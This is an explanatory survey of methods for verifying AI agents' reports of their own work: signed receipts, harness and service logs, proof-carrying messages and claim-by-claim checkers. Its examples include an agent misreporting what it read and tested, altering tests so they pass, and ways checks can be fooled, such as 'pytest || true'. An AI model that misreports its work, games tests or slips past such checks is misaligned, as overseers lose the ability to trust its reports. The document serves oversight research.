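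Comparing contents is safer. If the test service had included a hash of the code it tested, the developer could hash the pushed code and check whether the two matched, without relying on the clocks. Ghosh's protocol permits a similar check for claims about written files. The claim includes a hash of the content, so a receiver who has the file can hash it and check whether it still matches what the agent wrote. If there is no hash, the developer can rerun the tests.

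An old receipt may still be good evidence of an old event. Farley suggests that a verifier should by default reject a receipt more than 24 hours old if someone presents it as a current permission. An auditor checking what the agent was allowed to do last March should not apply this limit, because it would exclude the records the audit needs.

### What a passed test shows

When a test command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero means success. In Ghosh's protocol, a proven claim that tests passed means that a trusted executor, which runs calls on the agent's behalf, ran the exact command and received a zero. But some commands return zero even when tests fail. For example, "pytest || true" runs the test program pytest and, if it fails, runs a second command that always succeeds. Ghosh's verifier rejects claims based on such combinations and accepts only plain commands that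 start with one of 42 listed ways of running tests.

Plain commands can mislead too. In the Go programming language, the test command's "-run NONE" option selects tests by name and normally finds none, but the exit code is still zero. Test programs also read settings from the folder they run in, which the agent may have written. Ghosh therefore requires the receiver to compare the command with the test suites it has agreed to accept. That check doesn't cover the settings, so the receiver must control them another way.

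An agent can also weaken the tests. If a test expects a refund of $19.99 and the program returns $20.00, the agent can make the test pass by correcting the program or by changing the expected amount, and the test service would sign the same receipt either way. In the refund repair, the code host's list of changed files contains only refund.py, so the agent pushed no changes to the tests. But the list covers only what was pushed. If the test service ran files that the agent supplied, the agent could have altered a test for the 14:02 run and restored it before 14:12. A test service that takes its tests from a copy the agent can't edit would rule this out.

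A passed test can mislead even when no one has tampered with anything. The team may never have written a test for the kind of refund that goes wrong, in which case the receipt would be accurate but customers would still receive the wrong amount.

### Accurate records of false information

A harness can accurately record a tool's output even when that output is wrong, and Basu's receipts don't protect against this. If a compromised mail service returns a fake message from Alice, the harness hashes the false output and makes a valid receipt for it. An agent that then reports the message is reporting its evidence accurately. Basu's checker gave its highest trust level to some false claims, and he attributes most of them to errors in the tools' output.

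The same can happen with the reasons given for a decision. Farley's receipts may list why a gateway allowed an action, for instance that an outside administrator had confirmed the right to use some data. The receipt's signer writes that entry, including the administrator's name. Farley tells verifiers to treat the entry as the signer's own claim unless it has a separate valid signature from the administrator. The verifier must also have obtained the key for checking that signature elsewhere and know that it is outside the signer's control. Even then, the administrator could be mistaken about the data.

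Following this chain back to its source can therefore move the doubt to another party without removing it. That is often worthwhile, since the developer may have good reason to trust a bank's record of a payment more than an agent's summary of it. But that reason comes from what the developer knows about banks, not from cryptography.

### Proofs that a model ran correctly

Some researchers have proposed a stronger tool than receipts. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Applied to a language model, the statement is that a particular model, given the input x, produced the output y. In symbols, the proof establishes that

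y = M(x)

where M is the model's computation. The verifier doesn't have to run the model, and the owner can keep its parameters secret.

Suppose that y is the agent's report and contains the sentence "All tests pass." The proof shows that the model produced this sentence from its input. It doesn't show whether the tests pass, because the equation contains nothing about the tests. A model that invents a test result is still running its ordinary computation, so, as Basu points out, the invented result would pass the check.

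Such a proof does help with a different problem. A company that pays for an expensive model may suspect that its supplier has substituted a cheaper one, or that somebody altered the answer on the way. Basu suggests that a verifier could combine receipts and proofs. If the model's input contained a receipted test failure, and a proof showed that the model then wrote "All tests pass", the verifier would know from the receipt that the report was false and from the proof which model had written it.

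These systems are limited by which computation they prove. A proof that the test program ran on a particular version of the code and reported a pass would be direct evidence about the tests, though its value would still depend on how good the tests were. The proofs are also slow to produce. According to Basu, zkAgent takes minutes to prove a single query, and zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model alone, whereas his receipts add less than 15 milliseconds to a response.

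## Who has to sign a record for it to count as outside evidence?

A signed record is outside evidence for a claim only if the party whose claim is in doubt could not have produced or altered it. Whether a record qualifies therefore depends on whom the verifier doubts. If the verifier doubts the agent, the code host's receipt for the push at 14:12 is outside evidence, because the agent has no access to the host's signing key. But if the host billed the developer for a push that the developer says never happened, the same receipt would not be outside evidence, because the host could have produced it itself.

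A reader of an agent's report may doubt the model, the agent or the operator. A mistaken model writes something false but does not control the records. A compromised agent is controlled by an attacker, for example after following instructions hidden in a web page. Ghosh assumes such an attacker can write any message, choose any tool call and change any file the agent can change. A dishonest operator controls the harness, including its keys and logs, and may want the agent's work to look better than it was.

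Two different keys do not guarantee two independent parties, because one party can hold both. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype in which a witness countersigns the log of messages between organisations. The log and the witness had separate keys but the same administrators. The paper therefore treats the witness's independence as an assumption about each deployment, which the signatures cannot establish. A verifier has to learn who controls a key from another source, such as a contract or a company's ownership records.

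### What each signer withstands

| Signer | Mistaken model | Compromised agent | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, with its own key | No | No | No |
| The harness | Yes | Only if the agent cannot reach the key or the stored records | No |
| A proxy run by the operator | Yes | Yes, for calls that pass through it, if its key is out of reach | No |
| A separate executor and signing service | Yes | Yes, if the agent controls neither | Only if somebody else runs them |
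| The service that received the call | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it colludes with the operator |
| A human approver with a personal key | Yes | Yes, though the agent may mislead the person | Yes, if the operator cannot use the key |

An agent's signature does not make its statement more likely to be true, because a mistaken or lying agent will sign a false statement too. Ghosh raises the same objection to protocols that only authenticate the sender of a message, since the sender is the one whose claims are in doubt.

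A receipt signed by the harness, the software that runs and logs the agent's calls, remains reliable when the model is mistaken because the model never has the signing key. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes receipts that link each claim to its evidence. Its design relies on the harness being trustworthy and computes a hash of the whole record after the agent has answered. The hash can expose later changes but not a false entry made during the run. If the agent may be compromised, the verifier cannot assume that a log within the agent's reach is intact. A dishonest operator has the key and can make a valid receipt for anything.

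A harness can sign only for the calls it runs, and some agents that do long web tasks make their tool calls inside another company's system. Basu cannot issue receipts for those calls, so his checker fetches the cited pages again and repeats the agent's calculations.

**A proxy run by the operator.** A proxy is a separate program that handles calls between the agent and its tools. Farley objects to ordinary central logs because a malicious operator can alter or omit entries undetected. His own reference software is a proxy that signs its decisions, but an operator who runs it also holds the signing key, so the verifier still depends on the operator's honesty.

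Farley describes sending receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Linux Foundation's Sigstore project. Rekor adds its own timestamp, so a dishonest operator could not later pretend that a receipt was older than its entry in the log, though the operator could still invent the receipt itself.

Ghosh's protocol withstands a compromised agent because the agent controls neither the executor that runs the command nor the signing service that records the result. Whether it also withstands a dishonest operator depends on who runs the executor and the signing service. Ghosh suggests running the signing service under a different user account, on a different machine, or in a separately administered system, but the operator will often still control the other account or machine.

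Ghosh notes that the signing service uses one key to sign the agents' messages, the permissions based on human approvals, and the state of the log. Anyone who stole this key could write messages in any agent's name, invent permissions, and support them with fabricated records. Outside witnesses that countersign the log can expose some of the fabricated records, but they do not countersign messages or permissions.

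In the refund repair, the 14:02 receipt from the test service is good evidence even if the agent is mistaken or compromised. But if the operator runs the test service, someone who distrusts the operator has no reason to trust the receipt.

**The service receiving a call** observes what arrives and signs with its own key. Alshammari and Bahsi apply the same reasoning to messages between companies. Their verifier requires a receipt signed by the recipient as proof that a message reached the other company, and does not accept a log entry or an apparently working network connection instead.

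**A human approver.** If Alice signs an approval with a key that only she can use, neither the agent nor the operator can forge it. Many systems record approvals differently. In Ghosh's protocol, the person answers through an authenticated channel, and the signing service writes the approval into its log. The protocol rejects approvals from other agents or from the person who made the request. But the signing service's settings determine which account belongs to Alice, so an operator who ran the service could record an approval she never gave.

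### An attestation layer beside the agent

In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) proposes an "action attestation layer", a wrapper between the agent and its tools. For each call, the wrapper hashes the arguments, forwards the call and hashes the result. It sends both hashes, with an identifier, the tool's name and the time, to a component called the Verifier Stack, which signs them with its private key and stores the receipt in a log. The Verifier Stack also rejects actions that bypass the wrapper.

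A second layer of checks uses the log. Before the task starts, a structured file sets out the agent's goal and the actions it may not take. Simple rules and small language models check the receipts against this file as they arrive. If an action looks wrong, the system prompts the agent to justify it, and can also pause the agent or block its tools.

The agent does not sign the receipts, so they show only that the Verifier Stack recorded a call. They do not support Gupta's claim that they prevent an agent from denying what it did. The Verifier Stack runs as a local service alongside the agent. It withstands a mistaken model or a compromised agent that cannot reach the service's key, but not an operator who controls the machine.

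In 150 test runs, the full system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect an action that broke the rules, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. Removing the attestation layer added 13.4 seconds. These figures deserve caution because the paper is inconsistent. The text gives the improvement over log monitoring as 12.4%, but the two averages imply about 45%. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the results table. Gupta reports no test with a dishonest operator.

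### How Sello works

Sello, the protocol that Juan Figuera describes in *Notarized Agents*, is for an owner who trusts neither the agent nor the operator. The owner is the person the agent works for, here the developer. Sello has four defining properties:

1. The service that receives the call signs the receipt, using a key that neither the agent nor the operator holds.
2. The service encrypts the contents so that only the owner can read them.
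3. The receipt goes into a public Merkle log, and independent witnesses countersign the log's root.
4. The owner finds, decrypts and checks the receipts without relying on anyone in between to assemble them.

The first property makes the record independent of the operator, and the others make it usable. If the receipts were not encrypted, publishing them would expose the owner's business. If the log were private, the owner would have to trust whoever ran it. If the owner could not search the log, somebody else, probably the operator, would have to collect the receipts.

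The service also needs the right key to encrypt with, and it cannot simply ask the agent for it, because a compromised agent could supply the wrong one. Sello puts the owner's public key inside the agent's authorisation token, the credential that the agent presents when it calls a service. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so an agent that replaces the key breaks the signature. This protection depends on who issues the tokens, because an operator who issued them could put its own key in them.

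Suppose that the code host in the refund repair used Sello. When the agent pushed its change at 14:12, the host would:

1. check the signature on the agent's token and read the developer's public key from it;
2. perform the push, or refuse it;
3. write a record with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or was denied;
4. encrypt the record with the developer's public key;
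5. sign the encrypted record, together with a readable header that identifies the host's key, the log and the hash of the token;
6. send the result to a log named in the token, which returns an inclusion proof.

The standard record contains only hashes of what the host received and returned. The list of changed files would go into an optional field for the service's own data.

To find the receipt, the developer hashes the same token and searches the log for entries with that hash. The developer checks that each entry's header names the log that returned it, then checks the inclusion proof against the root that the witnesses countersigned. Next, the developer looks up the host's public key in a registry of services, checks the host's signature and decrypts the record. An entry that fails any of these steps is invalid. Other people who read the log can see which service signed an entry and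 the hash of the token, but not what the agent did.

The developer also has to trust the registry. In the first version of Sello, it is a signed file that matches keys to services, which Figuera calls a stopgap. The registry also lists stolen keys and the time from which each is invalid. The owner compares that time with the time the log accepted a receipt, because a thief can write any time inside the receipt itself. Forgeries logged between the theft and the listed time still pass.

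Making and checking receipts takes little computing time. On a laptop, a service typically took 0.45 milliseconds to make a receipt and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Figuera simulated the log on the same machine, so these figures exclude network delays.

Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt systems and listed none of them as using signatures from the receiving service. This seems to contradict the paper's description of one system, Signet, in which the server that receives a tool call signs its response with its own key. However, Signet lacks a public log and encryption to a separate key held by the owner.

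### Collusion

Sello assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, but to check a particular claim, the developer needs an honest service among those that took part in that action. If the code host signed a receipt for a push that never happened, an honest email service could not expose it, because the email service does not see pushes.

Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services as a partial remedy, not a guarantee. If an agent buys a laptop, the shop, the payment company and the courier could each issue a receipt. An operator who wanted to invent the purchase would need false receipts from all three, and a shop's receipt with no matching payment would look suspicious. Comparing receipts does not help with the push, which involves only the code host.

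The same company may sell the coding agent and run the code host. The operator and the attester would then be the same party, so collusion would not require a secret agreement between two companies. The host's receipt would still help catch a model's mistaken report of a push, but a developer who doubted the company would have no outside evidence that the push happened.

A dishonest service can also issue an extra receipt for an event that happened once. Under Sello's rule, the owner merges receipts that share the same key, token, type of action, input, output and time to the second. But the service writes the time in the receipt, so it could choose a different second for the extra one, and the owner would count two events.

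### Why a service would issue receipts

Receiver-signed receipts depend on services that have little reason to provide them. The service has to manage a signing key, write the records and send them to a log, while the benefit goes mainly to the agent's owner. A call to a service that does not take part leaves no receipt, and in May 2026 Figuera put adoption at zero.

Figuera suggests three ways this could change. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and a regulator could specify signed receipts as the way to meet that requirement. Companies that process agents' payments could refuse to settle a transaction without a receipt. Services that issue receipts might also be able to charge more if customers valued the evidence.

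The payment route seems the most plausible of these, because a service that wants to be paid has an immediate reason to comply. But it wouldn't cover actions that involve no payment, such as pushing code. The regulatory route could cover more kinds of action, but a duty to keep logs does not by itself require the receiving service to sign them. An operator could keep its own logs, and the owner would still have no record signed by the service.

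### Harness receipts and service receipts compared

Harness receipts have the advantage that an operator can introduce them alone, since Basu's scheme runs on any machine and needs no change to the services the agent calls. The scheme also covers work that no outside service observes. In the refund repair, only the harness could record the agent opening files, so even if every service adopted Sello, there would be no Sello receipt for "I read all 40 files".

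Harness receipts also address the most common problem documented so far, a model that misreports its work while the harness runs normally. They caught most of the false statements Basu planted in his tests. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer is both its operator and the reader of its report, so they have no separate operator to distrust.

Service receipts matter when the operator and the reader are different people. A company that sells an agent's work has a reason to make that work look successful, and it can do so because it controls the harness. Figuera argues that records made inside the operator's systems cannot settle the owner's doubts about the operator, however well the software signs them. The same applies when a developer runs the agent and has to convince a customer.

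Ghosh's separate signing service needs no cooperation from the services the agent calls, and outsiders can check its signatures, unlike Basu's HMACs. But if the operator runs it, the operator can still falsify the records. The developer could require a third party to run the signing service and the executor. This would protect against the operator without waiting for every outside service to adopt receipts, but the third party would have to be honest and competent, and it would see the details of the agent's work.

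In the refund repair, the developer can rely on the code host's receipt for the push even if the operator is dishonest, provided the host and the operator are independent. Only the operator's harness recorded the 31 opened files and the edit at 14:10. But the edit entry weakens the agent's claim that all tests pass, and an operator who wanted to flatter the agent would have had little reason to invent it. The developer can therefore give it more weight than an entry that supports the report.

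## How does a verifier match the sentences of a report to the records?

A report is prose, while a record has fields such as a tool name, a time and a result. Before a verifier can compare the two, it has to work out what each sentence claims and which record bears on it. Published designs divide the work differently, but most of them follow some version of these steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false separately, and word each one so that it makes sense alone.
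2. Decide the type of each claim, for example whether it concerns an action or a resulting state.
3. Decide which record would settle the claim.
4. Fetch that record from wherever it is stored, and do not rely on the agent's quotation of it.
5. Compare the claim with the record. A program can do this if the claim is exact, such as a number or a file name. Otherwise, show a reader (a person or a language model) only the claim and the record.
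6. Store the verdict with the record behind it, so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because a real record may support only part of what the agent claimed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* therefore counts evidence only if it matches the claim's object, conditions and state. In one of its cases, an agent added calls to a database program and reported that the change "ensures tables exist". The edit was real, but the routine they invoked discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A log entry for the edit would support "I added the calls" but not "the tables exist".

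### Two sentences from the refund repair

"I read all 40 files" contains two claims, that the program has 40 files and that the agent read every one. The list of files has to come from the code host, because an agent that overlooked a folder could read every file it knew about and still miss some. The second claim is an action claim, so the verifier fetches the harness log, including the logs of any subagents, and chooses a rule for what counts as reading. If 31 of the files were opened, a program removes them from the list of 40, which leaves nine. The stored verdict should name those nine files, the rule and the source of the log. The nine files contradict the claim if the log is complete, and only leave it unsupported if the log is incomplete.

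"I pushed the change" doesn't make sense alone, because "the change" refers to an earlier sentence. The full claim is that the agent sent its change to refund.py to the team's code host. The verifier should not add details the agent left out, such as a claim that the push went to the branch the developer wanted. The action took place at an outside service, so the best record is the code host's receipt. The verifier checks the receipt's signature and confirms that it records a push, that refund.py is among the changed files, and that the push came after the last recorded edit. All of these checks pass, so the claim is supported.

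Some claims have to be checked against records from several systems, so the verifier must work out which entries belong together. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a claim about whether an agent had permission for the external emails it sent in March. For one email, the agent's log includes a permission, and a separate authorisation server's log shows that a user approved it for the same recipient and hash. To check the whole claim, the verifier needs such a match for every email that the company's mail gateway delivered that month. The paper recommends logging a shared identifier with every email so that a verifier can pair the entries directly.

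### How far a program can get alone

*AgentLTL* (2026) includes a fully mechanical check, in which a program extracts every identifier, file path and number from an agent's answer and looks for each one in the tools' outputs. The researchers used it on questions about 16 collections of Python code, where a function name that appears in no output was probably invented. The check would do little to verify the report on the refund repair. "All tests pass" would pass because it contains no identifier, path or number. "I changed only refund.py" would pass if the file's name had appeared in any output, even in a list of files.

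Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used rules first and a language model for the rest. If a claim named a file or a command, a program linked it to the first log entry containing that name. Rules produced 45.2% of the verdicts and the model 52.8%. Linking to the first entry is loose because agents usually read a file before they edit it, so "I changed refund.py" could match the entry for reading the file. The model wrongly accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human reader of the same logs had marked unsupported.

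### Basu's tags

Basu leaves the first three steps to the model that writes the report. The harness gives the model each tool's output along with the receipt's identifier. A prompt then instructs the model to list the factual claims in its reply. The model tags each claim with the kind of source it came from and cites a receipt. The tag determines what the checker does next.

| Tag | Check |
|---|---|
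| Direct tool output | Find the cited receipt, check its HMAC, and compare the claim with the stored count and facts |
| Inference from tool output | Confirm that the premises appear among the stored facts |
| Outside source | Confirm that the agent fetched the source |
| Absence | Confirm that the tool returned no results |
| No evidence | Flag the claim as unverifiable |

If the model tags "Alice sent you 3 emails" as direct tool output and cites the receipt for the mailbox search, the checker can catch a wrong number or sender without interpreting anything. The user then sees the reply with trust levels ranging from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

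The method is fast because it needs no second model, but it depends on the reporting model following the prompt. About 92% of replies from Claude included the tags, compared with 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models. Basu treats a reply without tags as entirely ungrounded, which is cautious but can give the lowest label to a reply in which every sentence is true.

According to Basu, the checker can still catch wrong counts, false claims of absence and invented tool calls when the tags are missing. The claim is plausible for the first two, since a program can search the text for numbers and phrases such as "nothing found". Invented calls are harder to catch, because the checker detects them when the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, and an untagged reply may not cite a receipt.

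### Pramāṇa's four types

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) also takes its claim types from Indian epistemology, but it is designed for an auditor who may need to recheck a decision much later. The agent writes a structured record of each important claim, including its type, who made it and when. Each type has its own check, which returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

| Type | What the claim rests on | Check |
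|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A direct observation or a stored record | Fetch the record and compare the value |
| Inference | Earlier claims and a named method | Apply the method to the premises again |
| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Calculate the similarity again |
| Citation | An authoritative text | Fetch the text, compare its hash with the recorded one, and look for the quoted passage |

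Kadaboina's worked example is an agent that sets insurance prices. A measurement claim gives an applicant's debts, credit score and history of insurance claims. An inference claim is that the applicant qualifies for the second price tier, because their debts are below 40% of their income, their credit score is at least 700 and they have made no insurance claims in three years. A citation claim is a quotation from the company policy that contains this rule. The verifier fetches the applicant's record, applies the rule again and looks for the quoted passage in the policy. If all three claims pass, the auditor knows that the agent followed the rule, but not whether the rule is fair or statistically sound. Kadaboina ran the example with stand-ins for the company's real systems.

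Checks of measurements and citations are deterministic, so an auditor who repeats one on the same source gets the same result. The other two types are deterministic only if a program does the checking. A language model that runs on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same question, even with its settings fixed, so an auditor can repeat its check but can't count on getting the same result.

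A "verified" result can also be misleading for an analogy claim. If the agent recorded no similarity score, the claim passes the check whenever the calculation produces a score, even a very low one. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users require a recorded score.

In the refund repair, "I pushed the change" would be a measurement claim with the code host's receipt as its source. "The cause was a rounding error" would be an inference, but no fixed rule leads from the code to that conclusion, so a person or a language model would have to judge it.

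### SAURON's three roles

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes SAURON, a verifier that does not let the reporting agent choose the evidence. Researchers at Scale AI and the University of Arizona built it to grade agents against lists of criteria, such as "The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total". A verifier could check a report the same way, by treating each claim as a criterion.

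The work begins with an investigator, a language model that searches the log and the final state. It starts with a short description of the run and an excerpt from the agent's final message, and retrieves everything else through limited queries. When it finds something relevant, it proposes an "evidence atom" with three parts. In one example, an agent has updated a user's savings report, and the atom consists of:

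- a claim, that the stored goal for the house fund is $20,000;
- an evidence type, a value in the final state;
- a locator, the exact place in the stored data where the value should be.

The claim in an atom is the investigator's own statement about the evidence, not a sentence from the agent's report.

An evidence verifier then uses the locator to fetch the material. If it finds nothing there, it rejects the atom, as it does in the example when the investigator proposes that the agent emailed the report. Each of the twelve evidence types requires a particular kind of locator. For instance, a claim about the order of two events must cite two different log entries.

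Programs check exact claims, such as whether a call occurred or what value a field contains. Other claims go to a "faithfulness checker", a separate call to a language model that receives only the claim and the cited material. It is instructed to reject any claim that adds facts, infers a cause without support, or uses a word such as "always" that the material does not justify. The investigator receives the reason for each rejection and can try again.

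Once it has enough evidence, the investigator proposes a verdict, and a finalizer checks whether the verified atoms support it. The savings report gave the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Both figures were verified against their sources, and together they supported the verdict that the report did not match the data.

The finalizer is needed because a verdict may not follow from its evidence even if every atom is accurate. In the refund repair, 31 accurate atoms about opened files would not show that the agent read 40. SAURON requires evidence about the whole set for any criterion containing a word such as "all", but by default it checks this coverage separately only when it handles at least eight criteria together.

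In tests of SAURON, switching off the faithfulness checker, an isolated reader, reduced accuracy as much as switching off all checks on atoms. Sending exact claims to the faithfulness checker instead of to a program made almost no difference, though the test contained few such claims. The faithfulness checker therefore seems to account for most of the benefit of checking atoms.

Both kinds of check have gaps. The program that compares text values accepts any stored text that contains the expected text, so "approved" would match "not approved". The faithfulness checker receives at most 12,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end of the material, so it could miss evidence in the middle of a long file. The reporting agent may also have written some of the material, and the researchers acknowledge that such text can mislead the model.

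### One receipt for several sentences

*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a verifier attaches evidence to a whole passage. A "receipt" in this study is an unsigned list of evidence that a model gives for its own output. The model read 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers, and built a database of facts and short summaries. For each summary, it listed alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient on its own. After a retraction, a program kept a summary if at least one of its sets contained no retracted material.

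The prompt asked for the facts behind each sentence, but the software stored the answers as a single list for the whole summary. If a retraction removes the evidence for three sentences of a four-sentence summary, the program still keeps all four because the set of facts behind the remaining sentence is intact.

Choudhary tested the receipts by removing evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same summary from what was left. He removed the retracted papers in one test and all facts that used a particular kind of relation in the other. In both tests, about two-thirds of the clear results contradicted the receipt, and in every error the receipt kept a summary that the model no longer supported. The tests affected only 7 and 25 summaries, respectively, and the error rate was lower, at 41%, across ten further tests that deleted random papers.

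Choudhary then had the model write each summary as a list of sentences, each with its own evidence. These receipts agreed with the test in 100% of the clear cases for the retracted papers and 87.6% for the deleted relation. Because the program could delete individual sentences, it kept at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. When the model was asked for evidence covering a whole summary, the receipts were also reliable, but the program would have removed all 35.

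The new format also led the model to write more and shorter sentences, 857 averaging seven words instead of 181 averaging sixteen. A person might not want to read an agent's report in that style, but a verifier can keep the split version beside the ordinary one.

Choudhary's test measures whether the model would reach the conclusion again, not whether the remaining sources support it. A model may repeat a fact it learned in training even when none of the remaining sources supports it.

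The same problem occurs in ordinary fact-checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting such statements into parts helped when each part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but could be useless or harmful otherwise. A verifier that splits a report into twenty claims and compares them all with the same long log may therefore gain little.

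### Splitting and typing are interpretations

Steps 1 and 2 both require the verifier to decide what the agent meant. Language models usually split ordinary prose into claims well. Two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from texts for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one misstated the original, and another 13 were hard to understand without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) found faults in 11 of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions, most often a slight change of meaning, and correcting them barely affected the scores.

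Agents' accounts of their work may be harder to split into claims. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to extract claims from reports also extracted planned steps from agents' earlier messages. A hand check of 171 extracted steps found that 33 were not in the messages. For example, the model had turned descriptions of a fix into planned steps. The check covered only plans, so it does not give an error rate for extracting claims from reports.

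Even a rare splitting error can matter, because one word may decide the verdict. If the splitter reduces "I read all 40 files" to "The agent read the program's files", the 31 log entries appear to support the reduced claim. If it drops "only" from "I changed only refund.py", the verifier can confirm the claim without checking for other changes.

People and models can also agree about the evidence but interpret the claim differently. SAURON and human graders reached different verdicts on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of the disagreements were about what the criterion meant. One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime payment date as May 22, 2026. SAURON rejected a report that gave only "May 22", while the human graders accepted it.

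A verifier can at least keep the wording of claims from changing during the check. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of agents that do financial work, the audit agent receives a fixed list of claims and must return each one exactly once, with its wording unchanged. This stops the audit agent from adjusting a claim to fit the evidence, though any mistake made in splitting the report into claims remains. The audit agent also gives separate verdicts on whether the records of the run support a claim and whether the claim is true, since an agent may have accurately repeated a false source.

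Another weakness of self-tagging is that the model being checked chooses how the verifier checks it. Suppose the coding agent only read the test files, then wrote "All tests pass" and tagged the claim as an inference. Basu's checker would confirm that the premises came from real tool output, but it would not require a test run. The user would see that the claim was an inference, but not that the agent had not run the tests. Basu accepts that a dishonest model could also tag its inferences as direct tool output. The checker would then have to compare the claim's wording with the stored facts, which is less reliable.

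This can happen without dishonesty, since a model that has confused reading tests with running them would choose the wrong tag. Pramāṇa has the same weakness, because the agent that makes a claim also declares its type and source. A verifier can use an agent's tags to find records quickly, but it should decide for itself which record would settle the claim. For "All tests pass", that record is a test run on the final code, whatever tag the agent chose.

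## What verdict should a claim without outside evidence get?

The developer in the refund repair has no record that confirms or contradicts the claim "Alice approved it". Alice may have approved the change in a conversation that no software recorded, or she may never have heard of it. A verifier limited to "true" and "false" would have to guess. A third verdict, "unsupported", would let it report that it has no such record.

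To define the three verdicts, call any complete account of how the run might have gone a situation. It covers everything the agent did and the state it left behind. The records that the verifier trusts rule out some situations, and the rest are compatible with them. A claim is:

- supported if it is true in every compatible situation;
- contradicted if it is false in every compatible situation;
- unsupported if it is true in some of them and false in others.

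The code host's receipt rules out every situation in which the agent pushed nothing, so "I pushed the change" is supported. No record rules out either story about Alice, so the claim that she approved the change is unsupported. "Alice did not approve it" is also unsupported, because negating a claim swaps the first two verdicts but leaves "unsupported" unchanged.

A new trusted record can rule out situations that fit the earlier records, but it cannot add any. It may therefore settle an unsupported claim, but it cannot turn a supported claim into a contradicted one unless it conflicts with the earlier records. If it does, no situation fits all the records, and the verifier must stop trusting at least one of them before it can give any verdict.

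Taken literally, "every compatible situation" would include those in which somebody had forged a signature. Verifiers exclude these by assumption. Ghosh, for example, lists the assumptions behind the protocol's proofs, including unbroken cryptography, an honest signing service and honest executors.

### How trust changes the verdict

Suppose an agent reports "I read all 40 files" but the harness log doesn't show all 40 reads. The claim is contradicted if the developer trusts the log to be accurate and complete, but unsupported if the log may have gaps or the developer doesn't trust it at all. The agent's work and the log entries are the same in each case, so a verdict is incomplete without a list of the attesters it relies on. Withdrawing trust from an attester can only add to the situations compatible with the evidence, so it can make a settled claim unsupported but can never settle an unsupported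 one.

Designers also disagree about which parts of the system count as the agent. Basu doubts the model but trusts the harness, so he would count the log of opened files as outside evidence. Ghosh accepts a tool's result as outside evidence only if a separate, trusted program ran the tool and reported the result. An ordinary harness runs tools in the agent's own process, so under Ghosh's rule its log counts as the agent's own report.

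An unsupported claim can still be true. Ghosh tested 72 claims backed only by the agent's own report, half of them true and half false, and the verifier marked all 72 "unproven". Such a claim can even be very likely. In the customer-service runs that Advani analysed, perhaps 7% of the claims of success were false. The verdict describes what the records establish, so the reader needs other information to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

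### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, similarly distinguishes three kinds of claims that one agent sends to another. In the main example, an agent asks a second agent to refund $120 on an order. The first agent adds that a person approved refunds of up to $200 for that order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a named server. The second agent has to decide whether to pay.

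The name comes from proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of an untrusted program attaches a proof that it is safe, and the user checks the proof with a small trusted program. Ghosh's messages carry signed records instead of logical proofs, so the evidence is only as reliable as the party that signed it.

Every tool call goes first to the protocol's signing service, which allows the call, flags it, refers it to a person, or refuses it. The service then enters the decision in a Merkle log that the agent cannot write to.

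The service labels the record of a result T1 if the agent's own process reported it, and T2 if a separate executor ran the call and reported what it observed. A T1 record of a passed test therefore shows only that the agent reported a pass.

To send a message, the agent writes its request and claims, and picks the records meant to support each claim. The service supplies those records with inclusion proofs. The agent puts them into the message, then the service adds the time and a single-use number and signs the whole message. The receiver, not the service, checks whether the claims are true. It does this without contacting anyone, using public keys it obtained beforehand.

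The protocol has four types of claim, and each can come out as proven, unproven or failed.

| Claim | Proven if | Unproven if, for example | Failed if, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command passed | An executor ran exactly this command and it succeeded | Only the agent reported the success | The executor recorded a failure |
| A person approved a call | Linked records show the request, the person's answer and the call | The agent attached no evidence | The approval came from another agent |
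| The agent reached a server | A proxy counted a completed connection, or an executor's request succeeded | The records show only an attempt to connect | No attached record concerns that server |
| The agent wrote a file | An executor wrote contents with the stated hash to the stated place | The record gives an incomplete path that may or may not lead to the same file | The contents have a different hash |

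The verifier also returns "unproven" when it cannot determine whether a record matches the claim. For example, some software interprets the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while macOS connects to 127.0.0.1. An earlier version of the protocol used the first interpretation, so it accepted a record as proof that an agent had reached a machine it had never contacted. The verifier now returns "unproven" when programs may interpret an address differently.

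All four types concern single events in the sender's own run. The agent in the refund repair could claim that a test command had passed, that Alice had approved a specific call, or that it had written refund.py with specific contents. It could also say in the message text that it had read all 40 files, changed nothing else or produced a safe fix, but the protocol would not check those statements. Ghosh keeps the list short because each type needs an exact rule that every verifier applies in the same way.

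If any claim in a message fails, the receiver rejects the whole message. If none fails but some are unproven, the receiver gets the result "accept-unproven" and should treat those claims as the sender's testimony. A receiver can specify that a type of request, such as a refund, needs a proven approval. In strict mode, the verifier rejects any request that lacks one.

### What "failed" includes

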